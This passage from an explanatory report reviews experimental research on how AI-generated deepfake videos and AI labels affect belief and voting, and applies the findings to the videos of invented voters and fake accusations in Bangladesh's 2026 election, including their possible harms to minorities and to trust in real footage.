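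PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations* reports that in another experiment, deepfakes hurt the reputations of two real politicians, even among viewers who realised the videos were fake. American participants watched a deepfake of Nancy Pelosi, then a member of Congress, expressing sympathy for the rioters who broke into the US Capitol. Dutch participants watched one of Sybrand Buma, a moderate Christian Democrat, making an extremist speech against immigrants.

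Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, tested what happens when people learn beforehand that a video is fake. Their first two experiments, with 175 and 275 Americans, used a video of a fictional local official who seems to admit taking a bribe. In the third, 223 people in Britain watched a fictional vegan influencer confess to eating meat. Before watching, some participants read a warning that the video was a deepfake, and others read a general warning that deepfakes exist. In the control video, the noise of a slot machine covered the confession.

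The table shows the share of participants who thought the person was guilty and gave the video as a reason.

| What participants saw | Experiment 1, US | Experiment 2, US | Experiment 3, UK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control video | 12.0% | 10.4% | Not tested |
| Deepfake, no warning | Not tested | 86.5% | 87.5% |
| Deepfake, general warning | Not tested | 62.5% | Not tested |
| Deepfake, specific warning | 53.3% | 47.1% | 56.0% |
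| Real video, no warning | Not tested | 89.7% | 83.3% |
| Real video, general warning | Not tested | 82.1% | Not tested |
| Real video, specific warning | Not tested | 65.8% | 78.9% |

Participants also rated the official's guilt from −3 (definitely not) to 3 (definitely yes). In the second experiment, the average was 2.14 for the deepfake without a warning, 0.62 with the specific warning and −0.29 for the control video, so the specific warning removed about 63% of the deepfake's effect. But of the 47 participants in that experiment who saw a deepfake after either warning and recognised it as one, 21 still judged the official guilty because of it.

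Some of Clark and Lewandowsky's participants may have answered as they would about a film character, whom viewers can call guilty while knowing the story is invented. The researchers acknowledge that they can't rule this out. Bangladeshi voters were judging real parties, so they had more reason to discount a fake.

A later study, *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026), used a video more like the one in which a shopkeeper accuses BNP activists of eating without paying. In both videos, an unknown witness accuses someone else. The study included two experiments in Britain, each with 1,250 people. Participants read about a fictional hit-and-run, and most then watched an AI-generated woman say that she had seen the driver and that he was a local politician, Christian Whittaker.

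The woman's accusation in the video made participants more likely to think Whittaker guilty, whether or not they had been warned that the video was probably a deepfake. The warning reduced the effect in both experiments. It accounted for about 13% of the variation in guilt scores in the first and 6% in the second, after allowing for the other things the researchers varied. In the second experiment, some participants also heard that the woman craved publicity and had fraud convictions. Together, this information and the warning cut the video's effect by only about half, compared with an unwarned group who heard that she was a respected doctor.

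In the first experiment, the woman spoke with a British accent in one version and an Indian accent in the other. The British participants found the Indian-accented version more believable. Spearing and colleagues suggest that people notice the flaws in an artificial voice more easily when they know the accent well. If so, Bangladeshis may be better than these participants at hearing something wrong in a Bangla video, as Toma did.

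These experiments show that a fake accusation can influence people who know almost nothing else about the accused. Most Bangladeshi voters already had opinions about the BNP and Jamaat, so one more accusation of extortion would probably change their views less. The researchers also questioned participants within minutes, while a voter might see a video weeks before voting. None of the experiments tested a video of an invented voter endorsing a party, which was the most distinctive kind of video in the Bangladeshi campaign.

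### What an AI label does

Experiments suggest that AI labels would have reduced belief in the Bangladeshi videos a little, at least among viewers who noticed them.

Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, showed 7,579 Americans social media posts with misleading AI-generated images. In the first of two experiments, labeling the image only as AI-generated lowered belief in the post's claim by 0.14 standard deviations. If beliefs follow a bell curve, this would move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 44th. Labeling the image as manipulated lowered belief by 0.27 standard deviations. In the second experiment, labeling the image as AI-generated and potentially misleading lowered belief by 0.34.

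Facebook's "AI info" label resembles the weakest of these, the plain AI label. That label also made no clear difference to whether people said they would share or like a post, so Facebook's might not have slowed the spread of the Bangladeshi videos. Meta's stronger "High Risk AI" label might have done more.

*AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025) reports a similar pattern for text. In its survey experiment with 3,861 people in Britain, an AI label made a news article about a proposed policy seem less accurate but otherwise had limited effects.

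In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written argument for one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Reading it raised support by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. Telling people that AI had written it made almost no difference. The estimated effect compared with no label was 0.11 points, with a margin of error from −1.73 to +1.96.

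This result may not apply well to videos of invented voters. An argument about college athletes is equally good whoever wrote it, but the village woman's endorsement means nothing if she doesn't exist, so a label should matter more for her video. Gallegos and colleagues also chose policies that few people had firm views on, so the messages probably persuaded people more easily than party propaganda would.

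Real labels are also easier to miss than those in experiments. Spearing and colleagues showed their warning by itself for at least five seconds. Even in Wittenberg and colleagues' survey, where people looked at a single post, some said they had overlooked the label at first. Facebook users saw many posts in a row, and those who used Facebook Lite or a computer apparently saw no label at all.

Most of this research comes from the United States and Britain, and people elsewhere may react differently. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* cites a survey in which Americans said they would feel negatively about people who shared AI-generated content, while Mexicans and Brazilians said they would feel positively. Bangladeshis might see an AI label as a warning, or as a sign that the video is impressive.

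### What happens to posts without a label

Labelling some posts can make the others more believable. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* describes two experiments with 11,044 people in total. Participants judged unlabelled content to be more authentic when some of the other posts had labels.

Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, asked 1,354 people in the United States and the European Union to judge news posts with real or AI-generated images. Participants correctly rejected false claims with AI-generated images 84.9% of the time when the image had a label and 82.1% when it didn't. But they seem to have used the label to judge whether the claim itself was true. They became more doubtful of true claims with labelled AI images, and more likely to believe false claims with real, unlabelled photographs.

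Both findings are relevant to Facebook in Bangladesh, where only some of the AI-generated videos had a label. A viewer who noticed "AI info" on some of a page's videos might have assumed that the rest were real. The viewer might also have trusted old footage with a false caption more, because it would have no AI label. Such footage and forged photocards were more common than AI content among the falsehoods fact-checkers found, so better AI labelling could have made some of the more common fakes slightly more convincing.

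The gain from labels on false AI images was under three percentage points in that experiment, and the harm to other judgements also seems small. More than three-quarters of participants still wanted labels on social media. Labels are useful for telling people how a video was made, even if they do little to help people decide whether its claims are true.

### Would the videos "undoubtedly" affect voters?

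Sumon Rahman, who heads media studies and journalism at the University of Liberal Arts Bangladesh, told Abrar and Islam that the videos would "undoubtedly impact voters". His reasons were that most people know little about AI and that, during elections, they readily believe and share whatever favours their own side.

The detection experiments support his first reason. His second reason partly undermines his conclusion, if "impact" means changed votes. A Jamaat supporter may easily believe the shopkeeper's story about the BNP, but he was going to vote for Jamaat anyway, and a BNP supporter has a motive to doubt it. Videos that work this way would mostly make people surer of what they already thought. That could still affect the election by encouraging supporters to vote or to persuade their relatives.

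Abrar and Islam also cite the Greek professor Fereniki Panagopoulou, who found that parties use AI to tailor messages to particular groups of voters. Her finding has little bearing on the videos they counted, which were public posts that showed everyone the same thing.

Simon and Altay argue that people have overestimated AI's influence on elections, mainly because mass persuasion is difficult. Their best evidence comes from large experiments in real American campaigns. One study combined the results of 40 of these and added nine new ones. Its best estimate of the effect of campaign contact and advertising on people's choice of candidate in general elections was zero. In another experiment, about 1.7 million voters whom the researchers considered persuadable saw an average of 754 political adverts over eight months, with minimal effect. If hundreds of adverts did so little, a few short clips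 of invented shopkeepers seem unlikely to have changed many votes.

Simon and Altay also argue that more realistic false content isn't necessarily more successful. People accept it because it suits their views, and a crude fake is often good enough. Bangladesh fits this argument quite well, since much of the false content there was forged photocards and old footage.

The American results may not apply fully to Bangladesh. Simon and Altay describe party loyalty, often formed early in life, as one of the main influences on how voters interpret political messages. The Awami League was off the ballot in 2026, so its former voters had to choose another party or stay at home. The BNP and Jamaat had been allies until recently, which may have made it easier for voters to move between them. Both groups of voters could have been more open to persuasion than most Americans in a general election.

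Simon and Altay's essay also appeared in July 2025, when Bangladeshi supporters had just begun using Veo 3, and it draws mainly on the 2024 elections. They accept that cheap, realistic video could replace some cruder fakes, but call it an open question whether this would make false content more persuasive.

Simon and Altay's argument is weakest for false withdrawals. They note that people quickly accept some kinds of news, such as the death of Queen Elizabeth II, from sources they trust. The deepfake of Samiran Dewan imitated this kind of news, so it didn't need to change anyone's political opinions. Simon and Altay also concede that AI content could have a stronger effect where people have little other information, as may happen in a remote constituency on polling day.

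For the videos of invented voters, the evidence favours Simon and Altay over Sumon Rahman. Some viewers probably believed the videos, but the campaign experiments make a large shift in votes unlikely. Neither side has evidence that settles the question for a video falsely announcing a candidate's withdrawal in a close seat.

### Harms that don't depend on changed votes

A video can do damage without affecting how anyone votes. Miraj Ahmed Chowdhury of Digitally Right told Bubun and Ayon that people should distinguish harmless political expression from content that crosses a "harm threshold" by inciting violence or undermining the election. Md Abdul Alim, the former electoral reform commissioner, told Prothom Alo that, for example, a candidate's supporters might turn violent over an AI video that humiliates him.

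The videos of invented Hindus could also mislead people about a minority. Someone who sees several of them may conclude that most Hindus support Jamaat, though the clips are not evidence of what any Hindu thinks. Jamaat's opponents might then blame Hindus for backing a rival, and Hindus who oppose the party might wrongly think they are alone in their community. The fake Hindu woman who warned of exile to India could frighten families who never considered changing their vote. Researchers could test whether the videos distort beliefs about Hindu support by asking people to estimate how many Hindus support each party, before and after watching them.

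Fakes can also make people doubt real footage. In Clark and Lewandowsky's second experiment, falsely warning participants that a real video was a deepfake reduced the share who judged the official guilty because of the video from 89.7% to 65.8%. The general warning that deepfakes exist also lowered belief in the official's guilt when the video was real. Sarfraz and colleagues' participants, who knew that some clips were fake, mistook 36% of the real clips for AI-generated ones.

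Just watching AI videos may have a similar effect. *Seeing Is Not Believing* (2026) studied 100 people, some of whom watched AI-generated videos before real ones while the others watched only real ones. It found that realistic AI videos disrupted people's confidence in the real footage. A study of this size can't show how strong or lasting the effect would be across a country.

Politicians can exploit this doubt by calling genuine evidence of their wrongdoing fake, an advantage that researchers call the "liar's dividend". Ordinary users can spread such claims too. During the 2024 American campaign, people claimed that photographs of a crowd at a Kamala Harris rally were AI-generated, although thousands had attended and journalists had taken their own pictures (Atlantic Council, 2024). A real Bangladeshi shopkeeper who filmed party activists demanding free meals would have less evidence to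 support his video, and viewers who had seen the AI-generated shopkeeper might dismiss him as another fake.
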